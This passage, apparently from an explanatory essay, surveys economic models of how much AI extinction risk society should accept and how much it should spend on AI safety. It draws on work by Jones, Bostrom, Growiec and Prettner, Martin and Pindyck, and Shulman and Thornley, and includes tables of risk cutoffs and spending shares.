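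With γ = 2, rapid progress is worth the danger only if nearly all such catastrophes would leave most people alive, but with γ = 1, it is worth the danger even if all of them caused extinction. The comparison combines the views of two groups and treats a risk spread over 75 years as if it came at once, so it gives only a rough estimate of the trade-off. Jones also notes that the benefits and the danger are probably linked, because an AI able to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Pairing 10 percent growth with a risk estimate for ordinary AI would therefore make the trade-off look too favorable.

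### The value of a year of life in other calibrations

Growiec and Prettner use a model similar to Jones's but reach much more cautious conclusions. In their main example, the discount rate is 3 percent, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and γ is 1.5. The planner then accepts at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction. (They write 0.0028 percent in the text, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028.) With γ = 2, the limit falls to about 1 in 87,000.

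Most of the gap comes from how they set the value of life. Jones chooses ū to match a v of 6, while Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of subsistence. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum at around a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption with γ = 1.5, and about 47,000 times with γ = 2. No evidence on the VSL supports numbers that large. If a year of life is instead worth 6 times a year's consumption and nothing else changes, their cutoff with γ = 1.5 rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

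Their choice of zero matters much less with logarithmic utility, where it gives a v of about 11. The planner then accepts a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction in the same example.

Growiec and Prettner also drop Jones's assumption that any extinction would happen immediately. An AI might serve people well for decades before its goals drift or the side effects of growth become deadly. With logarithmic utility, the planner in their main example would accept certain human extinction 42 years after an AI takeover in return for 30 percent growth until then. Few people would endorse that choice, and it results partly from a discount rate that gives little weight to anyone alive after those 42 years. Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's willingness to move consumption between years may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat its own extinction.

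### One choice, or many

Jones's second model compares AI that carries a fixed extinction risk with a world without AI, where consumption grows by 2 percent a year forever and nothing threatens humanity. If growth without AI were only 1 percent, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 7.3 percent, assuming γ = 2 and 10 percent growth with AI. It would rise further if staying at today's level of technology were dangerous.

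The planner also cannot wait for a safer system or pay to make this one safer. Jones acknowledges both omissions. Later papers, including *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), study the timing of AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Accepting a 5 percent risk may be better than permanently banning AI but still be a bad choice if waiting ten years would reduce the risk to 1 percent.

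The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, considers what happens to a society that applies these cutoffs at several turning points. In harsimony's version of the model, AI also raises annual population growth from 1 to 2 percent. The acceptable risk ranges from 8 to 52 percent, depending on how quickly the value the planner places on an additional person falls as the population grows. A society that took a 52 percent risk three times would have about a one-in-nine chance of surviving.

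The extinction risk that gains in consumption alone could justify depends on whether utility has a ceiling. Suppose that each new AI system permanently doubles consumption, that there is no other growth, and that the planner always accepts the highest justified risk. With γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, and the highest justified risk is 7.7 percent for the first doubling, 3.7 percent for the second and 1.8 percent for the third. The total risk never exceeds one seventh, or about 14 percent, however many systems follow. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, the first doubling justifies a risk of 10 percent, and this falls slowly to about 5 percent for the tenth. The total risk is 54 percent after ten doublings and approaches certainty if the gambles continue.

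## How longer lives change the acceptable risk

The cutoffs so far assume that AI makes people richer but doesn't improve their health. An AI able to raise growth to 10 percent a year might also find cures for cancer and heart disease, and Jones shows that such cures can matter far more than the extra consumption. If AI halves mortality, the highest acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when γ is 3.

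### Why an extra year of life keeps its worth

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the average American's yearly utility only from 6 to 7. Another year of life adds 6 to 7 units however rich the person is, so the gains from longer lives are not capped in this way.

Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because a person in the model loses the same thing whether they die from ordinary causes or in an extinction. Suppose AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes by half a percentage point but raises the yearly chance of extinction by the same amount. Each person is as likely to survive the year as before, so any rise in consumption leaves them better off.

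The higher cutoffs come from the model with a single, permanent decision. Without AI, people face a 1 percent chance of death each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, the chance falls to 0.5 percent and life expectancy doubles to 200 years. The planner's effective discount rate drops from 2 to 1.5 percent because more people survive to enjoy later years. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, welfare with AI is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, compared with 325 without it. The cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent.

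Nearly all of this comes from the fall in mortality. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff would still be 26 percent.

The next table assumes 10 percent growth with AI. Jones gives the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 at today's consumption, and the other figures follow from the same model.

| γ | Higher consumption only | Higher consumption and half the mortality | Same, for a society ten times richer |
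|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% | 53% |
| 1.27 | 16% | 39% | 32% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 25% |

The cutoffs in the last column level off at 25 percent because a very rich society with a high γ cares almost entirely about how long people live. The planner is then comparing years gained with years lost, so a higher value of life raises both sides of the comparison equally.

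The rising value of life is therefore a reason to develop AI faster as well as a reason for caution. With γ = 2, a society ten times richer than today's United States would accept only a 0.5 percent risk for faster growth alone, but a 25 percent risk if AI also halved mortality. The income elasticity of the VSL also matters less once AI saves lives, because society would accept a 25 percent risk even in the most cautious row of the table.

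Even if AI cut mortality by only a tenth, the cutoff for γ = 2 would nearly double, from 4.9 to 9.7 percent.

### Low discounting and extra people

Without mortality gains, a planner in Jones's model who gives more weight to the future accepts less risk. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk, even for a singularity. This is because extinction would destroy an endless future, while infinite consumption adds only a limited amount of utility to each year of it.

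Mortality gains reverse the effect of a lower discount rate on acceptable risk. Jones lowers the effective discount rate without AI from 2 to 0.55 percent. For a singularity with γ = 2, this reduces the risk cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if mortality halves.

The 91 percent figure depends heavily on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate per person constant, so when fewer people die, the population's annual growth rate is permanently half a percentage point higher. After 1,000 years, there would be about 150 times as many people as without AI. The planner counts the welfare of all these people and discounts the future so little that their welfare outweighs almost any risk to the people alive at the start.

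Jones argues that the extra people are not essential, and gives a second example without them. In it, the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed number of years, and the planner does not discount the future. Doubling the length of life doubles total welfare, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent.

This shows that a large risk can be acceptable without additional births, but 50 percent is still far below 91 percent. A closer comparison keeps Jones's discount rates and fixes the number of births each year, in a population that would be stable without AI. The cutoff then falls from 91 percent to 34 percent. With ordinary discounting and 10 percent growth, it falls from 29 percent to 21 percent. Extra births therefore account for most of the 91 percent but less than a third of the 29 percent.

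### Surgery for a fatal illness

An analysis can also leave out future generations entirely. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) does this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper about AI far more capable than humans. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, and he considers only people alive today.

Bostrom thinks that building such a system is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some writers use. A healthy person who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation will probably die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

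In Bostrom's simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone at once. Life expectancy rises if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, which Bostrom uses as a medium rate, the remaining 40 years count as 18 and the 1,400 years as 33, so the limit falls to 44 percent.

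The acceptable risk falls further if extra years lose value as a life gets longer. Few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom represents this with a curvature of 0.26, based on research in health economics. This curvature applies to the total amount of life a person gets, discounted and adjusted for quality, so it is not comparable with Jones's γ, which applies to consumption. Combined with the 3 percent discount rate, the curvature lowers the limit to 35 percent. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 61 percent.

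### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, waiting can reduce the danger, as when a patient waits for a better surgeon. Safety research lowers the danger by a constant percentage each year, but 2.5 percent of people die each year while they wait.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by about 5 percentage points. The 2.5 percent of people who die that year lose an even chance of surviving a launch, which offsets only about 1.25 points of that gain. As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it, and people who die while waiting lose a better chance of surviving a launch. After 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 percent, further delay loses more than it gains.

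The table gives the best delay, in years, for several versions of the model. Each row adds one assumption to the row above.

| Version | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 | 11.3 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 75.8 |
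| Life twice as good after launch | 0 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 0 | 27.1 |
| Diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 31.7 |

If the risk starts at 5 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is zero in all four versions. Very fast safety progress also shortens the delay, because the safety work is finished sooner. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves each year, the best delay is less than four years in all four versions.

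The risk is still substantial after these delays. In the last version, a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year is still 21 percent at the best launch date, and one that falls by only 1 percent a year is still 48 percent.

Safety research may also change speed. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. In one scenario, such a system is five years away and the initial risk is 50 percent. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until the system exists, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for a few months and 25 percent a year for another year. The best pause after the system is built is 1.3 years. If developers could also speed up the first stage, they would do best to build the system at once and then pause for the same period. Bostrom calls this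 "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Killing most people so that others live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that the simple model therefore gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, since the survivors could have children.

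Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy would rise, not what risk is acceptable. It ignores who gains and who loses, as well as the diminishing value of extra years. Killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. Even a fair lottery leaves very unequal outcomes, which many people object to.

The reader answered that the problem remains in the models with a delay. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, launching at the time that maximises life expectancy still carries a 32 percent chance of killing everyone.

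In his reply, Bostrom gives good reasons to reject the lottery but does not explain why the gamble with extinction is any better. Jones's model, which also treats the two as equally bad, has the same problem. Jones acknowledges that many people see them differently and that allowing for this could lower the cutoffs.

### Future generations and people's own wishes

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's focus on people alive today, which he finds especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the case for protecting the far future. In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they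 were serving their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

That is probably true of governments, but giving future people even a small weight makes a large difference to the launch date. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If people would give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4 in Bostrom's first timing model, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 percent.

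Binder reached a similar conclusion in an earlier model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). In this model, a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

People alive today also care about one another, so a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake even if she would gain from an early one. Bostrom answers that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait, so the two effects may roughly cancel. He gives no data on how strong these feelings are, and parents may well care more about their children's survival than children care about their parents'. The argument also covers only living relatives. People who want their family line or humanity to continue have a further reason to avoid extinction, which Bostrom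 leaves for a separate analysis.

Haggstrom objects more broadly that the models count people's welfare and largely ignore their preferences. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. No survey supports that guess, but the models do not refute it, because they assume how much people value very long lives. VSL studies cannot settle the question either, because they concern lives of ordinary length.

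### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery comparison also assumes there is no other treatment. Several readers suggested alternatives, including cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them) and research on ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but noted that research on ageing has so far been slow and that very few people have signed up for cryonics.

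In Bostrom's scenario with a system five years away and a 50 percent initial risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as the system exists, before anyone releases it. With an initial risk of 80 percent, the pause lengthens from 2.2 to 7.4 years, or to 22 years if people discount the future at 1.5 percent instead of 3.

The treatments would not have to be available yet. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive now could expect to live to see it.

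One reader fairly objected that the paper models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The main results assume that mortality stays constant until launch, so they overstate the harm of waiting if medicine improves during a long delay.

### How much AI might reduce mortality

Neither Jones nor Bostrom presents evidence that AI would cut mortality by as much as their models assume. Jones cites AI's use in protein folding, drug discovery and medical imaging, and argues that an AI capable of producing 10 percent growth would surely reduce mortality too. This makes some reduction plausible, but Jones chose the assumption that AI would halve mortality as an illustration.

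Bostrom's 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07 percent a year. He assumes that new medicine would give everyone this rate for centuries. In support, he cites a book on nanomedicine, his own earlier book on superintelligence and an essay by Amodei, all about what future technology might do. A smaller gain in lifespan would still raise the acceptable risk, but by much less. If superintelligence added 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit in the simple model would be 33 percent without discounting, or 15 percent with a 3 percent discount rate.

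Past progress has been slow by comparison. At the 1.2 percent annual decline that Jones measured for the United States, death rates would take about 58 years to halve. AI might speed up the discovery of treatments, but doctors still have to test them in clinical trials and health systems have to deliver them to patients worldwide. Bostrom expects these delays to prevent systems just short of superintelligence from reducing mortality quickly. He assumes much larger gains after a successful launch of superintelligence, without modelling the same delays.

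In Jones's model, a delay in reducing mortality does not by itself remove the case for taking risks. If growth rose to 10 percent on the day of adoption but mortality halved only 20 years later, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 29 to 23 percent.

The assumption about mortality without AI matters more. Jones keeps it at 1 percent a year forever. If mortality instead fell by 1.2 percent a year until it had halved, AI would only bring forward a gain people would get anyway, and the cutoff would be about 13 percent.

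Less dangerous AI might also provide some of the medical benefits. A system that designs drugs may not need the abilities that make superintelligence a threat. If safer systems could deliver half of the reduction in mortality, only the other half would count in favour of the dangerous system, and the cutoff for acceptable risk would fall from 29 to 18 percent.

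## Applying the value of life to extinction, and what to spend on prevention

A society that accepts the danger from AI can also pay to reduce it, an option the risk cutoffs leave out. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much that could be worth. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the United States produces per person in a year.

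The amount is large because the payment protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40. It also fits the ratio of 6 from Jones's earlier work, since 6 percent of $40,000 a year for 40 years is $96,000.

Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which AI might become dangerous, $100,000 is 6 to 12 percent of annual output. People should pay no more than that to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

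### The comparison with Covid-19

Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, and Jones puts the mortality risk at around 0.3 percent. People stayed at home and businesses closed, which cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones suggests a comparable effort could be worthwhile. In 2020, Hall, Jones and Klenow calculated that Americans should be willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic that would kill 0.44 percent of them.

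Jones does not want to take the analogy too far. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount to lose. The 0.3 percent is also the risk that remained after people took precautions, so it does not measure how many deaths the precautions prevented. If they prevented as many as occurred, Americans gave up about $3,400 each to avoid a 0.3 percent risk, or $1.1 million per life saved. That is about a ninth of the official VSL, though many of the people who died were old and had fewer years left to live.

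At the same rate, removing a 1 percent risk would justify a loss of 13 percent of one year's GDP instead of 118 percent. The pandemic is good evidence that a rich country will accept a large economic loss to reduce a risk of less than 1 percent, but poor evidence that the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

### From small risks to large ones

The VSL comes from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1 percent risk is 100 times larger. The utility function shows how far we can stretch the rate. With γ = 2 and a v of 6, a person's utility is 7 − 1/c, where today's consumption is 1. Someone who faces an immediate risk of death p has an expected utility of 6 × (1 − p). If they instead pay to remove the risk and live on c from then on, their utility is 7 − 1/c. The two are equal when c is 1/(1 + 6p), so the largest share of consumption they would give up for good is

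6p / (1 + 6p).

The table compares this with simple multiplication and with two other values of γ. These shares follow from the same function, but Jones does not calculate them.

| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 37.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% | 62% |

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk gives an accurate enough estimate of what people would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk, but the estimate is far too high for a 10 percent risk. People pay for each further reduction in risk out of a smaller budget, and each remaining dollar matters more to them.

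Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, derive the same kind of formula from a different question. They ask what fall in everyone's consumption would be as bad as the death of a given share of the population. They set the VSL at 7 times lifetime consumption. With γ = 2, the death of 5 percent of people is as bad as a 26 percent fall in consumption, and the death of 10 percent is as bad as a 41 percent fall.

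Multiplication errs in the opposite direction when people are asked to accept a risk. With γ = 2, a person would need consumption to triple to accept a 10 percent risk of death, whereas multiplication gives a rise of 60 percent. Above a risk of one in seven, no increase would be enough. A society could therefore refuse to take on a 15 percent risk however much its consumption would rise, yet be unwilling to spend more than about half its consumption to remove the same risk if it already faced it.

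### A model of spending on safety

In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety over about ten years. At the end of that period, humanity either goes extinct or survives, and the danger is then over. Spending on safety lowers the chance of extinction but cannot eliminate it.

The best division satisfies

spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

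Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption. Jones now uses consumption of $56,000 per person, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. (Dividing 180 by 40 years gives a v of 4.5 instead of 6.) With a 1 percent risk and a cautious guess of 0.01 for effectiveness, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

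The full version needs a curve for how risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent without spending, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remained, and so on. By the end of the ten years, an average 40-year-old would have 30 years left to live, so Jones reduces the value of life accordingly.

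The resulting share is 15.8 percent of GDP in every year of the decade. Spending that much lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption (baseline value) | Lower value and resulting share of GDP | Higher value and resulting share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5%: 8.3% | 2%: 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
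| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (50%) | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| VSL ($10 million) | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives (10) | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

These figures exclude future generations. If the person also cares about one future generation as large as today's population, and values each of those lives twice as much as the remaining life of an average American, the share rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

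The input in the table that matters most is the size of the removable risk, which is the product of the first two rows. Each of those rows changes the answer by about 15 percentage points. More effective prevention can reduce total spending, because people solve more of the problem before spending reaches 15 percent of GDP.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the inputs at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and the VSL ranged from $5 million to $15 million.

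| Simulations | Average share of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value on future generations | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| One future generation | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| No value on future generations, risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

The runs with no spending combine a low risk with money that does little to reduce it.

### Ten years of costs

These shares are too high for the inputs that produce them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. Jones calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk, which is half the total, is worth only 0.6 years of GDP, and this spending eliminates two-thirds of that half. The spending comes to about $40 million per expected life saved, four times the VSL.

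The discrepancy comes from the length of the period. Jones credits the spending with ten years of effect but subtracts the utility lost from only one year of lower consumption. If we count the loss in all ten years and change nothing else, the best share is zero in the baseline and in every other case in the first table. With one future generation, it falls from 29.5 percent to about 5 percent. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are too high as well.

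The corrected model still implies heavy spending if the risk is large. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the best amount to spend is zero for any risk below about 2.4 percent, 8 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk, and 16 percent for a 10 percent risk. The forecasts described earlier fall on both sides of the 2.4 percent threshold. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5 percent, would justify spending if the danger came within a decade, but not if the risk were spread evenly over the rest of this century, which would make it about 0.7 percent a decade.

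How much to spend now depends mainly on how much risk the first dollars are assumed to remove. In the baseline, one percent of a year's GDP, or about $310 billion, removes only 0.7 percent of the removable risk. If the same amount removed half, the person in the model would spend about 0.5 percent of GDP a year and end the decade with almost none of the removable risk left. Large sums therefore make sense mainly when safety research is neither nearly hopeless nor very easy.

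A simpler test doesn't use the curve. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, so an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 3 million. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers it by about 1 in 9 million.

Income affects this test only through the VSL. If Americans became ten times richer, the VSL would rise to about $48 million with an income elasticity that starts at 0.6, to $100 million with a constant elasticity of 1, and to more than $1 billion with γ = 2. Under any of these estimates, a richer society should pay more dollars for the same reduction in risk.

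### Present spending

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right amount "is way bigger than anything we’re spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about a third of what the country spends on all research.

Philanthropists give far less than that to AI safety, though their giving is growing fast. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, the grantmaker Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, and the running total on its website then rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and SFF $20 million to $40 million. If Longview kept up its pace, the three would give nearly $500 million in 2026, or less than 0.002 percent of US GDP.

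This leaves out other donors, governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. But even a total of $10 billion would be about 0.03 percent of GDP.

Correcting for the ten years of costs lowers Jones's rough figure of 1.8 percent of GDP to 0.18 percent, or about $56 billion a year. That is still more than 100 times what the three funders planned to give. The comparison relies on a guessed effectiveness of 0.01, but it suggests that present spending could be far too low even if the headline figure of 8 percent is far too high.

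Such sums may be hard to spend well. Few people are trained in AI safety research, and a sudden tenfold increase in funding might mostly raise their salaries. But safety spending does not all have to go to research. Most of the 4 percent of GDP that Americans lost to Covid-19 was economic activity they gave up, and a society could likewise make itself safer by giving up some of the profits from dangerous systems. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research.

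### Cost-benefit analysis without longtermism

Many philosophers who worry about extinction are longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future goes well. They often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more on prevention than they do now without relying on this premise.

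The analysis covers catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. Combining these figures gives about 17 percent for the century and 1.85 percent for the next decade. An American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade is then about 1 percent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

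Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, for example with prototype vaccines and a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion. They assume that the whole set would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit with deliberately unfavourable numbers:

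- At least five-ninths of the world's population would die in a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the low end of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a 7 percent discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.

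About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass the test even if people born later are given no weight. The benefits are more than 20 times the costs with a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 percent, and the effect that Shulman and Thornley consider more likely, 0.5 percentage points.

The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much the spending would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This is a reasonable way to explain the claim, but it isn't evidence for it. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the chance of extinction by less than 0.005 percentage points, so Shulman and Thornley assume the same amount is more than 20 times as effective. Their measures also cover pandemics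 and nuclear war, and governments know more about what to buy to reduce those risks.

The AI part of the budget is easier to justify. On the same unfavourable numbers, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by at least 1 in 65,000. Anyone who puts the danger from AI at several percent would struggle to argue that $10 billion of research and oversight could not reduce it by that much.

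Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also limits how much a government should spend on prevention. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming would accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or pay scientists not to work on anything that could be dangerous. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would reject such a policy and that it would add little safety anyway, because the best measures already pass the cost-benefit test and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. If a risk is 1 percent and two programmes would each halve it, the first lowers it by 0.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.25.

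If returns diminish that steeply, the best budget is large compared with present spending but small compared with Jones's shares.

### Whether extinction is the sum of separate deaths

Both calculations add up the value each person places on their own life. They therefore treat a 1 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a random 1 percent of people, as Bostrom's simple model does.

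People who die separately usually leave heirs, which is one way their deaths differ from an extinction. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the loss from a death is the utility of living minus the utility that remains afterwards, which comes partly from children and others inheriting. Suppose the thought of one's children inheriting makes up for a quarter of the loss. The VSL then measures the other three-quarters, so the loss in an extinction, which leaves no heirs, is a third larger than the VSL.

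The same feature prevents Martin and Pindyck's model from showing how a richer society should value its survival. They set the VSL at a fixed multiple of wealth, which implies an income elasticity of exactly 1, but they also use a γ of 2 or more. These assumptions are compatible in their model only because the utility that remains after a death also depends on wealth. With γ above 1, the gap in utility between living and dying shrinks as people grow richer. That may be acceptable for a pandemic, where survivors take over the wealth of the dead, but an extinction would leave no survivors to do so.

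Other differences make preventing extinction worth less than the sum of the values of individual lives. A parent may pay for safer brakes partly so that their child doesn't grow up without a parent, but this reason disappears if the child would die too. There would also be no survivors to grieve, as there are after separate deaths. It is hard to say whether these adjustments are larger than those in the other direction, and VSL studies cannot help, because they concern accidents and illnesses that leave most other people alive.

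US regulators have argued that people who care about their neighbours' safety also care about what their neighbours have to pay for it, so the two concerns cancel out if analysts count both. Shulman and Thornley accept this argument for people alive today but point out that it does not apply to future generations, who will not pay for what we spend now.

People also have projects that need someone to continue them. A scientist who works on a disease that will take a century to cure, or a couple who restore a house for their grandchildren, would lose much of the point of their work if humanity ended. Economists cannot infer from wages or prices how much these people would pay to prevent that.

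Surveys suggest that many people see extinction as different in kind, but only after some thought. Schubert, Caviola and Faber, whose study Shulman and Thornley describe, asked people to compare human extinction with a catastrophe that nearly causes it. Only 23 percent judged extinction to be uniquely bad. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The answers depend strongly on how researchers ask the question, and they do not put a price on the difference between extinction and near-extinction.

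Shulman and Thornley would count such concerns by what people are willing to pay for them. Their main example is refuges in which a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge would save too few of the people alive today to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if each American were willing to pay $5 a year for the sake of humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. US agencies have already counted such moral commitments. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on access for disabled people, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

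### Several catastrophes at once

Societies face other threats besides AI, and the amount people would give up to avert several threats is not the sum of what they would give up to avert each one. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with γ = 2 and two catastrophes, each of which will certainly halve consumption at a later date unless averted. If there were only one catastrophe, people would give up 33 percent of their consumption, now and later, to avert it. If the other were still going to happen, they would give up 40 percent, because they would expect to be poorer and so value their remaining consumption more. To avert both, they would give up 60 percent, which is less than the 80 percent they would give up if the two amounts could be added.

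Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since people would give up 40 percent to avert either catastrophe alone. But after paying for one, they would give up only 33 percent of what they have left to avert the other. They do best to avert one catastrophe and endure the other, even though the two are identical.

Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real threats, using rough estimates of the likelihood, damage and cost of prevention for each. The threats are a deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. AI is not included. Averting any one of them on its own is worth more than it costs, but with γ = 2, society should avert only five and leave out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With γ = 4, it should avert a climate catastrophe but leave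 out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. With logarithmic utility, it should avert every catastrophe whose prevention is worth more than it costs.

For AI, this matters only if the spending is large. With γ = 2, if a country gave up 10 percent of its consumption for AI safety, its people would value each remaining dollar 23 percent more. If v started at 6, their VSL for all other hazards would fall from $10 million to about $8 million, so regulators would have to relax some rules on cars and factories. If AI safety takes only 0.1 percent of consumption, officials can judge it separately from other hazards.

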